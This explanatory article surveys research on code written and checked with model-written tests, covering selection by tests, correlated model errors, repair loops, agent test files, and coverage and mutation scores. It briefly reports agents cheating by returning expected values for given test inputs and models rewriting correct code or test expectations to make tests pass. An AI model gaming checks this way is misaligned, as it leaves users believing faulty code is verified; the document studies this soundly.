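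A steadier signal isn't necessarily more accurate. In an experiment that scored Qwen3-235B's programs against its test suites, the exact score, which counts only suites passed in full, ranked the programs slightly better than the graded score. With five suites on LeetCode, the exact score's rank correlation with true correctness was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the graded score, although the graded score's signal-to-noise ratio was about a hundred times as high. The graded score still tends to choose better programs, which Menet and colleagues attribute to its lower noise. But when GPT-OSS-120B's quantum programs were compared only with each other, the graded score led to a right choice slightly less often, 47.1% of the time compared with 47.7% for the exact score.

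Grading does not help with shared mistakes either. In the original museum matrix, without the extra program, the graded version of CodeT scores program 1 at 0.42 and program 3 at 0.48, so it chooses the wrong one. Program 4, like program 3, charges twelve-year-olds, so it matches program 3 on three of the five tests but program 1 on only two. This shared error raises the scores of both programs 3 and 4.

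### Whether code and tests reflect the same reading

Menet and colleagues also compare a model's programs with its tests. They call a model code-test calibrated if any given program is as likely to pass a test suite from the model as it is to behave identically to another program from the model. For example, if 60% of a model's programs make admission free at age 12, 60% of its test suites should accept a program that does so.

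If a model is calibrated, choosing the program that most others agree with should work as well as choosing the one that passes the most test suites. In experiments by Menet and colleagues, choosing by tests worked better across models and datasets, and they conclude that current models are miscalibrated. For GPT-OSS-120B on the quantum problems, choosing by graded test results scored 54.1%, and choosing by graded agreement among programs scored 47.1%. But the definition of calibration concerns exact agreement, and the exact versions of the two methods scored 48.5% and 47.7%, each with a standard error of 0.4 points, so this case is weak evidence of miscalibration.

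A well-calibrated model can still be wrong. If a model makes the same misreading in 80% of its programs and 80% of its test suites, it is perfectly calibrated, but most of its faulty programs will pass its tests. Tests can help correct programs only if the model sometimes avoids in a test a mistake it made in the code.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers encountered shared mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

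John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it with AI coding agents. In the original, 27 programmers at two universities worked without contact on a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than independence predicts, because the programmers had trouble with the same parts of the task. Later work by the same team traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in certain geometric calculations.

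Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-test screen, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. The most common mistake was again geometric. The specification calls for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Even versions from different agent systems often failed together. Of the 158 such pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

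Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one version that failed 10,469 times; without it, the single-version average would have been about 173. The share with no failures rose less, from 56% of single versions to 68% of groups of three.

### How often language models fail together

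*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond a single specification, using programs from 12 models for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. For each pair of programs, it compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 3 of 30 tests, for instance, 0.3 shared failures are expected by chance. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Part of the overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, but shared failures make a majority vote less reliable whatever their cause.

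Nogueira and colleagues compared the improvement from a vote among three programs with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Three programs from the same model achieved 27% of that expected improvement, and three from different models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, had little effect. They also manually reviewed about 650 faulty programs and found that programs that failed in different ways could share the same fault. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of looking at overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring its layout.

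Studies outside programming also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The legal result probably overstates the problem for code, because a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

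It is unclear whether better models will reduce this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate models agreed more often. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, though a strong model's own programs still tended to fail together. The first study looked at matching wrong answers, mostly to multiple-choice questions, whereas the second looked at failures on the same tests. Neither included the strongest models of late 2026.

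### Using a second model for the tests

Having one model write the program and another write the tests would probably help somewhat, since Nogueira and colleagues found that different models fail together less often than copies of one model do. But their experiment measured agreement among programs, not between programs and tests, and two different models can still share many mistakes.

Mixing models can also reduce accuracy. The most reliable pairing in that study, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, was right 97% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B alone was right 98% of the time. InCoder's programs, by contrast, did much better with tests from code-davinci-002, but probably because code-davinci-002 wrote better tests, so the result doesn't show how much independence contributed.

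*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) reports that models often produce similar-looking programs that are wrong, so selecting by consensus across models favours the common error. It calls this the "popularity trap". Choosing the program least like the others worked substantially better in that study. The study compared programs as text rather than by their test results, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to CodeT.

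*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested a second model more directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from written requirements, along with its own tests. A verifier, either the same Claude model in a fresh conversation or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then wrote new tests, first from the requirements alone and afterwards with the code in view. Sion and April planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services and counted how many each suite caught over five runs, for a maximum of 230. After they corrected an error in their test runner, the counts were 196 for the original tests, 221 for the fresh Claude's tests and 200 for GPT-5.5's tests.

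A fresh start helped a good deal, and a different supplier added almost nothing to the builder's own result. This fits with *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), which found that tests written without sight of faulty code catch more faults. But with only one pair of models, Sion and April can't separate the effect of a different supplier from the effect of a weaker test writer. GPT-5.5 also used about 70,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per service and run, compared with 126,000 for Claude.

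A more serious limitation is that Claude's own programs were all correct. The planted faults show which behaviours a test suite leaves unchecked, and a fresh look is good at finding those gaps. But because Claude hadn't misread the task, the faults can't show whether a second model would repeat the first one's misreading. A direct test would start with programs that one model got wrong without planted faults, then compare that model's tests with those of an equally capable model.

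Even two models with unrelated weaknesses would work from the same description. Most of the programs that all three groups of reviewers missed in Dong's study seem to have had descriptions that didn't specify the required value. Another model can't recover a requirement that the person asking for the program never wrote down, but that person can supply it, as the museum's manager could by saying what a twelve-year-old should pay.

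## Writing and repairing code against self-written tests

CodeT uses tests only to choose among the programs a model wrote, without changing them. In test-first generation, the model has the tests before it writes the program, so they influence the code itself. The model usually also sees the test results and revises the program to fix any failures.

*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 87 papers and related records, distinguishes between showing a model tests and showing it test results. Tests in the prompt add to the task description. For example, a model given `fee(12) == 0` no longer has to work out whether "up to" includes age 12. A failure report shows how a particular draft behaves. If a system that uses both does better than a single attempt, the gain may come from the extra information, the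 feedback, or simply the additional attempts.

### How the repair loop works

For the museum's ticket function, the loop runs as follows.

1. The model reads the description and writes tests.
2. The model writes the function.
3. The computer runs the function on the tests.
4. If a test fails, the model gets a report with the input, the expected result and the actual output.
5. The model revises the function and the computer runs the tests again, until they all pass or the rounds run out.

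Suppose the model writes `age < 12` in the function and `fee(12) == 0` in a test. The test report lists an expected value of 0 for input 12 and a returned value of 10. The model changes `<` to `<=`, which corrects the function.

But suppose the function correctly has `age <= 12` and the test is `fee(12) == 10`. The report looks the same, except that the test expected 10 and the function returned 0. It doesn't show which of the two is wrong. A model can find that the test is at fault by rereading the description. If it instead changes `<=` to `<` to match the test, every test passes, but the museum charges twelve-year-olds 10, when the first draft correctly let them in free.

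GPT-4o rewrote a correct program to fit one of its own incorrect tests on a HumanEval problem called `can_arrange`. The problem asks for the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the number before it. GPT-4o's first program was correct, but the test expected 1 where the problem description requires 4.

Some systems also let the model edit the tests, which could preserve the correct program in this case. But Liang and colleagues point out that a program may pass after such an edit either because the test improved or because it became weaker.

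### Self-debugging with self-written tests

The `can_arrange` case comes from *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Xiancai Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often the loop helps. Four models, now old, each wrote a program and ten tests per problem from the description, then had up to two rounds of repair. The problems came from HumanEval and MBPP, along with 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

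In some runs, the team told the model only whether its program had passed. In others, it also gave the model the failing input, the expected result and the actual output. For comparison, the team also ran the loop with the benchmark's own tests. This table gives the percentage of HumanEval+ problems solved after two rounds.

| Model | First attempt | Benchmark's tests, full report | Own tests, pass or fail only | Own tests, full report |
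|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |

All four models could repair programs when the tests were correct, but made their programs worse when they used their own tests. Detailed failure reports did more harm than a bare "fail", presumably because they include the wrong expected result and the model writes code to produce it. The damage was smaller on the extended version of MBPP, where GPT-4o gained a point with pass-or-fail feedback.

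On HumanEval, 89.8% of the expected results in GPT-4o's tests were right. But when it wrote ten tests per problem, all ten were right for only 59.2% of the problems, and a single wrong test is enough to fail a correct program. With twenty tests per problem, the share of problems with no wrong tests fell to 48.2%.

About 41% of GPT-4o's test suites had at least one wrong expected result, while only about 12% of its first programs failed the HumanEval+ tests. Even if every wrong program came with a faulty suite, about 29% of problems had a correct program and a suite it couldn't pass. So most of the failure reports were about programs that needed no repair. Chen, Tao and colleagues found the same pattern on both HumanEval and MBPP. A wrong program can also pass its tests, in which case the loop stops and the model never tries to fix it.

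On the contest problems, most of the programs that failed were actually wrong. That is mainly because there were many more wrong programs to begin with. Suppose a right program fails its own tests 35% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time. If 90% of programs are right, about 80% of failures are false alarms. If only 45% are right, the figure drops to about 26%, although the tests are no better. (In practice the tests would probably be worse on harder problems, which offsets some of this.)

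GPT-4o benefited from the change. After two rounds of pass-or-fail feedback, its score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% on LiveCodeBench overall and from 33.1% to 40.0% on the medium problems. The other three models didn't gain overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with the same score it started with when given pass-or-fail feedback, and fell from 55.8% to 49.3% with full reports, dropping at every level of difficulty. So a failure report is more likely to be correct when a high share of the programs are wrong, but the model still has to be able to use it.

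The team then left out the expected results, so the model saw a test input and the values of the program's variables at each stage of the run, but not whether the test had passed. On LiveCodeBench, all four models improved after two rounds, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On HumanEval+, three improved by 0.6 points, which is one problem out of 164, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.8 points. The gains are tiny, but they suggest that the harm came from the expected results rather than the inputs.

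### Tests from people and tests from the model

Tests that a person supplies are more likely to be right than the model's own, and putting them in the prompt generally helps. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that every model it studied wrote more accurate code with test cases in the prompt, even when the instructions said that the tests were only for evaluation. The models did best when they saw all the tests, newly solving more problems than they newly failed.

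A higher score doesn't show that the model adopted the rule behind the tests. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), who also wrote the survey, checked this directly with 20 kinds of task whose descriptions leave one point open, such as whether a value equal to a threshold is included. The model got the description and three examples, in two versions that had the same inputs but whose expected results followed different rules. A model succeeded on a pair only if both of its programs followed their assigned rule on new inputs.

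The five small models in the study succeeded on between 11.1% and 65.8% of the 120 pairs. The two best, both 27-billion-parameter Qwen models with reasoning turned off, wrote both versions correctly every time when the rule was stated in words. They could write the code but didn't always infer the rule from the examples. The best model followed the rule it already tended to choose in 95.6% of cases and the less usual one in 70.3%. So a museum manager who adds `fee(12) == 0` to a request can't assume that code from a model of this size will pass that test, and someone still has to run it.

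Another experiment in the same paper compared different sets of three tests for 180 problems. The sets chosen to catch many faulty programs caught 30.3 percentage points more of them than the sets chosen to catch few. But when the models saw the tests before writing code, the better sets changed accuracy by only −0.6 to +1.1 points.

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop to repair code against human-written and model-written tests. On each problem in SWE-bench Verified, the system proposes a change to the project's code, runs the tests, has a separate model investigate each failure with a debugger, and tries again, up to ten times. The system can't change the tests. GPT-5 wrote and repaired the code, and in one version of the experiment Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests.

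The system solved 94.3% of the problems with tests written by people. With model-written tests it solved 68.0%, at about four times the cost per problem. When every model-written test was valid, meaning it failed on the original code and passed after the official fix, the system solved 93.3%. Han and colleagues conclude that writing the tests is now the hard part and that it doesn't matter who writes them as long as they are valid.

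That conclusion is probably too strong. The human tests were the same ones that graded the result, so 94.3% measures how well the system satisfies tests it can see. Some of those tests check for details the description never mentions, as in the `get_annotation` case that OpenAI found, and seeing them gives the answer away. And the problems for which a model writes only valid tests are probably the easier and clearer ones, so a high success rate there is unsurprising. (The team also left out 45 of the 500 problems that its system couldn't run.)

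A common worry is that a system told to pass given tests may cheat, for instance by returning the expected values for just those inputs. Three programmers inspected 800 runs with human-written tests and found only seven cases of cheating, which the team counted as failures. But the system had been built to make cheating difficult and had no permission to edit the test files.

A simpler approach is to tell the model to write tests first. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tried this on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified with a coding agent, a model that works in a loop of reading files, running commands and editing code. The model was a compressed 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent solved 31% of the problems with or without the instruction, but with it, the share of previously passing tests that the agent's changes broke rose from 6.08% to 9.94%. When the agent also got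 a list showing which existing tests related to which files, that share fell to 1.82%, and the agent solved 29% of the problems.

Alonso and colleagues take this to mean that instructions to test first can backfire. The evidence for that is weak, because 683 of the 799 tests broken under the test-first instruction came from four problems in which every existing test failed. On two of those four, the agent without the instruction had produced no change, so it could not have broken any tests. The share of changes that broke at least one test was 30.2% without the instruction and 33.3% with it.

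Other results are even less conclusive. The survey by Liang and colleagues cites two written guides to test-driven development for agents. One raised the success rate from 21.4% to 28.6% on 14 tasks, and the other lowered it from 80% to 70% on 10 tasks, so each change was a difference of one task.

There is better evidence that tests catch more faults when they are written before the code. Konstantinou and colleagues had five models write programs for three benchmarks and kept only faulty programs that failed no more than half of the official tests, a deliberately difficult set. Tests written first caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the difference.

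### What test feedback cannot fix

Menet and colleagues, whose work on graded similarity was discussed with CodeT, also prove a limit on how much repair can achieve. They treat repair as a repeated gamble in which the model proposes a program and tests, sees the results, and proposes again. They assume that the model roughly follows a strategy called Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. They argue that this is plausible because models train on many records of failed attempts followed by a working solution.

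A program earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model can't see this reward, but it can see the share of its own tests that the program passes. The rest of the reward is hidden. A wrong program that passes all its tests has a visible part of 1 and a hidden part of −1. "Regret" is the gap between the reward of the best possible answer and the reward the model gets, added up over T rounds. The theorem says that, on average,

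regret ≤ β√(T × Γ) + T × Δ.

Γ measures the model's uncertainty about test results over all the rounds, and β grows slowly with the number of possible answers. Dividing by T gives the average regret per round, which is at most β√(Γ/T) + Δ. If Γ levels off, the first term shrinks with more rounds, because the model learns from running code how the language and its libraries behave. The second term stays the same, so the bound never drops below Δ. With β√Γ = 0.4 and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.5 for one round, 0.3 for four and 0.14 for a hundred.

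Δ is the average shortfall that would remain if the model knew the result of every test on every program. Suppose the museum's description had said only "free up to 12", and 80% of people who write that mean to include age 12. A model that picks each reading as often as people mean it is right with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so Δ is 0.32. Always picking the more likely reading would cut the shortfall to 0.2. More test runs can't reduce it below that, because both versions of the function run without errors and only the museum knows which one it wants.

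The proof assumes that the visible and hidden parts of the reward are independent. This is a strong assumption, because the hidden part is whatever remains after subtracting the visible part. But the point about ambiguity doesn't depend on the details of the theorem.

To estimate Δ, Menet and colleagues compared repair using the official tests with repair using the model's own. After ten rounds with Qwen3-235B, the gap was 30.7 percentage points on the hard part of BigCodeBench and 16.1 on the quantum-programming problems. On LeetCode puzzles it was about zero, so the model's own tests worked as well as the official ones. LeetCode descriptions usually include worked examples, which resolve many ambiguities. When they added examples and a description of the official tests to the quantum problems, the improvement from ten rounds of repair grew from 3.2 to 7.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified,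 the gap with MiniMax-M2.7 was 5.3 points.

Ambiguity can't fully explain these gaps. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 worked from the same descriptions as Qwen3-235B, but they improved a great deal with the official tests and hardly at all with their own. Some of the gap must come from how well a model writes tests, and a better model could close that part without help from the user.

A system could use an estimate of Δ to decide when to ask the user a question. The proposed method generates several programs late in the loop and estimates Δ from how often two of them behave the same. The estimates were 27.1% on BigCodeBench and 11.7% on the quantum problems, fairly close to the measured gaps. But if all the programs share a misreading, the estimate is zero, and the system doesn't ask the question that could have corrected the misreading.

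### Five thousand agent runs

In most of these experiments, researchers decided how the model would use tests. Zhi Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied what agents do when they can choose. They analysed 3,000 runs by six models on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The agents worked through a simple command line, and their instructions included one sentence recommending that they test edge cases.

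| Model | Runs with a new test file | Problems solved | Printed values per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.2 wrote a test file in only 12 of its 500 runs and still came within 2.6 points of the top model. The two models that wrote test files most often solved far fewer problems. GPT-5.2 may have tested its work in other ways, since the count leaves out the project's existing tests and short checks typed into the command line. The other two models may simply be weaker, so their results don't show that writing tests hurt them. Agents also ran their test files more often on problems they failed to solve, 6.45 times per run compared with 4.82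 on problems they solved, most likely because they kept trying when they were struggling.

To get better evidence of cause and effect, the team reran four of the models with different instructions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had to write at least one new test file, while Kimi and DeepSeek were told not to write any.

| Model and instruction | Runs that switched as asked | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
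|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of problems solved is statistically significant. The result is fairly clear for GPT-5.2, because nearly every run switched from having no test file to having one and the total stayed the same. 27 problems went from unsolved to solved, and 27 went the other way. With only one run per instruction, we can't tell how much the tests caused these shifts rather than ordinary variation between runs.

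The results for Kimi and DeepSeek are less certain. Both solved fewer problems without test files, and the intervals extend to a loss of about six points. Across the two models, 113 problems went from solved to unsolved and 91 from unsolved to solved, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen, Peng and colleagues rightly decline to call the two conditions equivalent. Still, for somebody who pays by the token, halving Kimi's input may be worth solving 13 fewer problems out of 500.

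The contents of the files help explain why they made so little difference. Across five models (excluding GPT-5.2, which wrote too few), the files contained 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions. A statement such as `print(fee(12))` shows the agent what the function returns, but it contains no expected result, so a wrong answer can't make it fail. The agents mostly used these files to see how the code behaved, which is a sensible way to debug but doesn't produce a test suite.

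The study measured whether tests helped the agent that wrote them, not whether they would help anyone else. A test can be useless to an author who already believes the answer is right and still show a reviewer that it is wrong. But a reviewer who received these files would have to read the printed values and judge them, because an automatic system that looks only for failed assertions would report no problem.

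The presence of a test file is weak evidence that the program is right. Kimi wrote one in 97.5% of the runs that solved the problem and 97.8% of those that didn't. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 84.9% and 79.7%. DeepSeek showed the largest difference: it solved 63% of the problems for which it wrote a test file and 40% of the others, perhaps because some of its runs went wrong before they reached testing. Asking a strong model such as GPT-5.2 for tests made its output about a fifth longer and had no measurable effect on how many problems it solved. A reviewer who wants tests from such a model can therefore get them with little extra output, but whether they are worth reading depends on what they check.

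## How thorough model-written tests are, by coverage and mutation score

Researchers usually measure a test suite's thoroughness by its coverage and mutation score. Coverage is the share of the program that the tests run, and mutation score is the share of small, deliberate changes to the program that the tests catch. Software can calculate both without a description of what the program is supposed to do. This makes them easy to obtain, but it also means that neither can show whether a test's expected result is right.

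### Statement and branch coverage

Both kinds of coverage are simple fractions:

statement coverage = statements that the tests run ÷ all statements in the program

branch coverage = branches that the tests take ÷ all branches in the program

A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision, such as the true or false outcome of an `if`. Many tools count lines instead of statements, which makes little difference in practice.

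The museum's function, as the model delivered it, has three statements and two branches:

```python
def fee(age):
    if age < 12:
        return 0
    return 10
```

A test with age 5 runs the `if` and `return 0`, so it covers two of the three statements and one of the two branches. Adding a test with age 30 brings both figures to 100%. The tests still miss that the function overcharges twelve-year-olds, because neither uses an age near 12.

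Branch coverage is the stricter measure. Suppose the function instead set the price to 10, changed it to 0 if the visitor was a child, and then returned the price. A single test with a child would run every statement but never take the branch for adults.

Neither kind of coverage depends on the assertions. The bare calls `fee(5)` and `fee(30)` reach 100% without checking anything.

### Mutation score

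To measure mutation score, a tool makes many mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each, such as `<=` in place of `<`. The tool then runs the tests on each mutant. If any test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant; otherwise, the mutant survives.

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants that a test could kill

Here are five mutants of the museum's function and the results of three tests, all of which pass on the function as delivered.

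| Change to the function | `fee(5) == 0` | `fee(30) == 10` | `fee(12) == 10` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age < 12` becomes `age <= 12` | passes | passes | fails |
| `age < 12` becomes `age > 12` | fails | fails | passes |
| `age < 12` becomes `age < 13` | passes | passes | fails |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | fails | passes | passes |
| `return 10` becomes `return 11` | passes | fails | fails |

The tests at ages 5 and 30 kill three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. The two surviving mutants show that neither test checks the boundary, a gap the coverage measurement did not reveal. Adding `fee(12) == 10` kills both and brings the score to 100%.

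But `fee(12) == 10` asserts the buggy result. The two mutants that only this test kills, `age <= 12` and `age < 13`, both correctly implement the museum's rule, so the last 40 points of the suite's mutation score come from failing correct code.

The test that would expose the fault, `fee(12) == 0`, can't raise the mutation score because it already fails on the delivered function. Mutation testing has to start with passing tests, since otherwise a failure on a mutant couldn't be attributed to the mutation. So a high score shows that the tests closely check the program's current behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct.

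Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original. If a tool changes `age < 12` to `age <= 11`, the function returns the same price as before for every whole-number age, so no test with such an age can kill the mutant. If the tool counted this mutant, the best possible score in the museum example would be five out of six, or 83%. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so tools avoid the kinds of change that often produce them, and a good suite may still score below 100%.

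### Full coverage with a low mutation score

Model-written test suites often run nearly every branch of the code but miss many of the small faults that mutation testing introduces. *Impact of Code Context and Prompting Strategies on Automated Unit Test Generation* (Walczak, Tomalak and Laskowski, 2025) reports on six models that wrote tests for twelve Python methods from a small shopping-cart program. The program was written for the study so that no model could have seen it in training. When the models saw the full code, nine of their twelve suites reached 98% branch coverage, the highest possible because one branch was unreachable. Ten of the twelve had mutation scores between 41% and 54%. The other two, both by Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 86% and 87%.

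A software developer's suite for the same program had 98% branch coverage and a mutation score of 44%, so people have this problem too. (Walczak and colleagues designed the mutants by hand, and these scores aren't directly comparable with those from automatic tools.)

In the most extreme case, a model's tests for one HumanEval problem covered every line and branch but killed only 4% of the mutants (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*).

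### Using surviving mutants to improve the tests

Wang and colleagues built a system called MUTGEN that tells the model which mutants its tests have missed. It works as follows.

1. MUTGEN removes the comments from the code and has the model write a short summary of what the code does.
2. A standard tool, PITest, creates the mutants and reports whether the existing tests killed each one, ran the changed line without noticing, or never reached it.
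3. The model gets the summary, the code and the list of missed mutants, and writes new tests.
4. MUTGEN runs the tests and asks the model to repair any that fail.
5. The cycle repeats until the score stops improving, or for at most four rounds in the experiments.

One of the programs checks whether a date is valid. For months with 30 days, it rejects any day below 1 or above 30. One mutant changes "below 1" to "1 or below", which wrongly rejects the first of April. The model, Llama 3.3, tended to test day 0 and days from 2 upwards, none of which can kill this mutant. With an ordinary prompt, its tests for this program scored 53%, and four rounds of prompting didn't raise the score. When the prompt listed the missed mutants, the score reached 70% after one call and 100% after two rounds.

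The full experiment used 104 Java versions of HumanEval problems and 100 medium or hard LeetCode problems. EvoSuite, in the first row below, is an older tool that searches for tests that maximise coverage, without using a language model. The MUTGEN results are from a single pass.

| Method | HumanEval: line coverage | HumanEval: mutation score | LeetCode: line coverage | LeetCode: mutation score |
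|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 95.6% | 69.5% | 99.0% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3 without mutation feedback | 96.2% | 77.9% | 96.3% | 69.9% |
| MUTGEN | 98.3% | 89.5% | 98.4% | 89.1% |

The three methods reach nearly the same line coverage, but their mutation scores differ by up to 30 points. After four rounds, MUTGEN's tests killed 93.3% of the HumanEval mutants and 94.7% of the LeetCode mutants.

Part of this gain is probably specific to the measure, because the feedback and the final score both came from PITest's standard set of changes. Wang and colleagues left testing MUTGEN on real bugs for future work. Other components also contributed to the gain. When they removed one component at a time, the score fell the most without the summary.

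The repair step is more worrying for anyone who wants to know whether a program is correct. If a test expects one value and the program returns another, MUTGEN tells the model to replace the expected value with the returned one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the code is correct. Mutation feedback can't supply the correct expected result, even when it leads the model to the right input. For the museum's function, the surviving mutant `age <= 12` would direct the model to test age 12, but the repair step would then replace a correct expected price with the wrong one that the function returns.

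### Complex functions and whole projects

Scores on short textbook problems are a poor guide to performance on ordinary software. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,909 Python functions from public code for a benchmark called ULT. Each has a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10, which roughly means at least ten independent paths through the code, compared with two for the museum's function. They left out any function whose tests they could find in a large public collection of code, because a model might have memorised those tests.

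Twelve open-weight models wrote five tests for each function in the ULT benchmark, one at a time, with instructions to make each test different from the previous ones. The five tests covered an average of 45.1% of the lines and 30.2% of the branches. The same models covered 92.2% of the lines and 82.0% of the branches on TestEval, a benchmark of LeetCode-style problems. Coverage fell as functions became more complex. One Qwen model covered 43% of the branches in the simplest group of ULT functions and 2.4% in the most complex group.

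The paper also reports an average mutation score of 40.2% on ULT, but this figure is hard to interpret. With one test per function, the average score was 20.3%, although only 12.7% of the tests were correct. A test must pass on the original function before it can kill a mutant, so an average over all the functions, which is what the paper's formula implies, could not exceed 12.7%. The abstract gives the share of correct tests as 41.3%, which also conflicts with the results in the body of the paper. The coverage figures don't have this problem, but the models are old and none has more than 33 billion parameters.

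Newer models also reached low coverage when they had to write tests inside an existing project. *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,642 functions from real projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. The highest line coverage in any language was 43.5%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Go. The highest in Rust was 11.6%, by the same model. The models often failed because they called functions that don't exist.

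Le Quang and colleagues also found tests that passed without directly calling the function they were supposed to test. For example, a test for the sorting helper `doSort` only called `Circle`, a function that uses `doSort` internally. The helper still counts as covered, even though the test never checks what it returns.

Coding agents do far better, most likely because they can explore a project, run their tests and fix the errors. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) deleted the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 5, Cursor on Grok 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.6 Sol. To make memorised tests less useful, they renamed things in the code and removed most of the documentation.

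| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Line coverage | 92.6% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Average number of tests per project | 299 | 162 | 47 | 263 |
| Tests that still pass on an emptied program | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

For the last row, the researchers replaced the body of every function with a stub that does nothing useful and counted the tests that still passed. A reviewer learns almost nothing from such tests. They made up roughly one in eight of the tests written by Claude Code and Cursor, but the rate for tests written by people was not much lower.

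In Rust, the three agents covered 84% to 91% of lines, compared with 11.6% for the best model in XREPOTEST. The comparison is rough because the projects and models differ, but a gap that large suggests that running and fixing the tests raises coverage substantially.

The agents' lead over people shrank as projects grew. On projects with fewer than 1,000 lines, Codex scored 83.7% and people scored 67.4%. On projects with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex did about as well as people, and only Claude Code stayed far ahead. Pasternak and colleagues point out that companies often have better tests than the open-source projects in their sample.

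Much of the agents' advantage came from writing more tests. In C++, for instance, Claude Code averaged 219 tests per project, while people averaged 49. The human average of 263 in the table comes mostly from very large Python suites. Across all the projects, each human-written test covered 8.5 lines, compared with 2.2 for Claude Code and 11.6 for Codex. Someone who has to read the tests may prefer Codex's 47 to Claude Code's 299, despite Codex's lower score.

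A simple change to the prompt may also improve the tests. In a separate analysis of 675 Codex runs, the agent made no attempt to measure coverage in 55.7% of them, so it could see that its tests passed but not which code they missed. In 15.3% of runs, it left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped something it could have tested. A prompt that warned Codex about these and other failures improved most of the measures on a sample of 41 projects.

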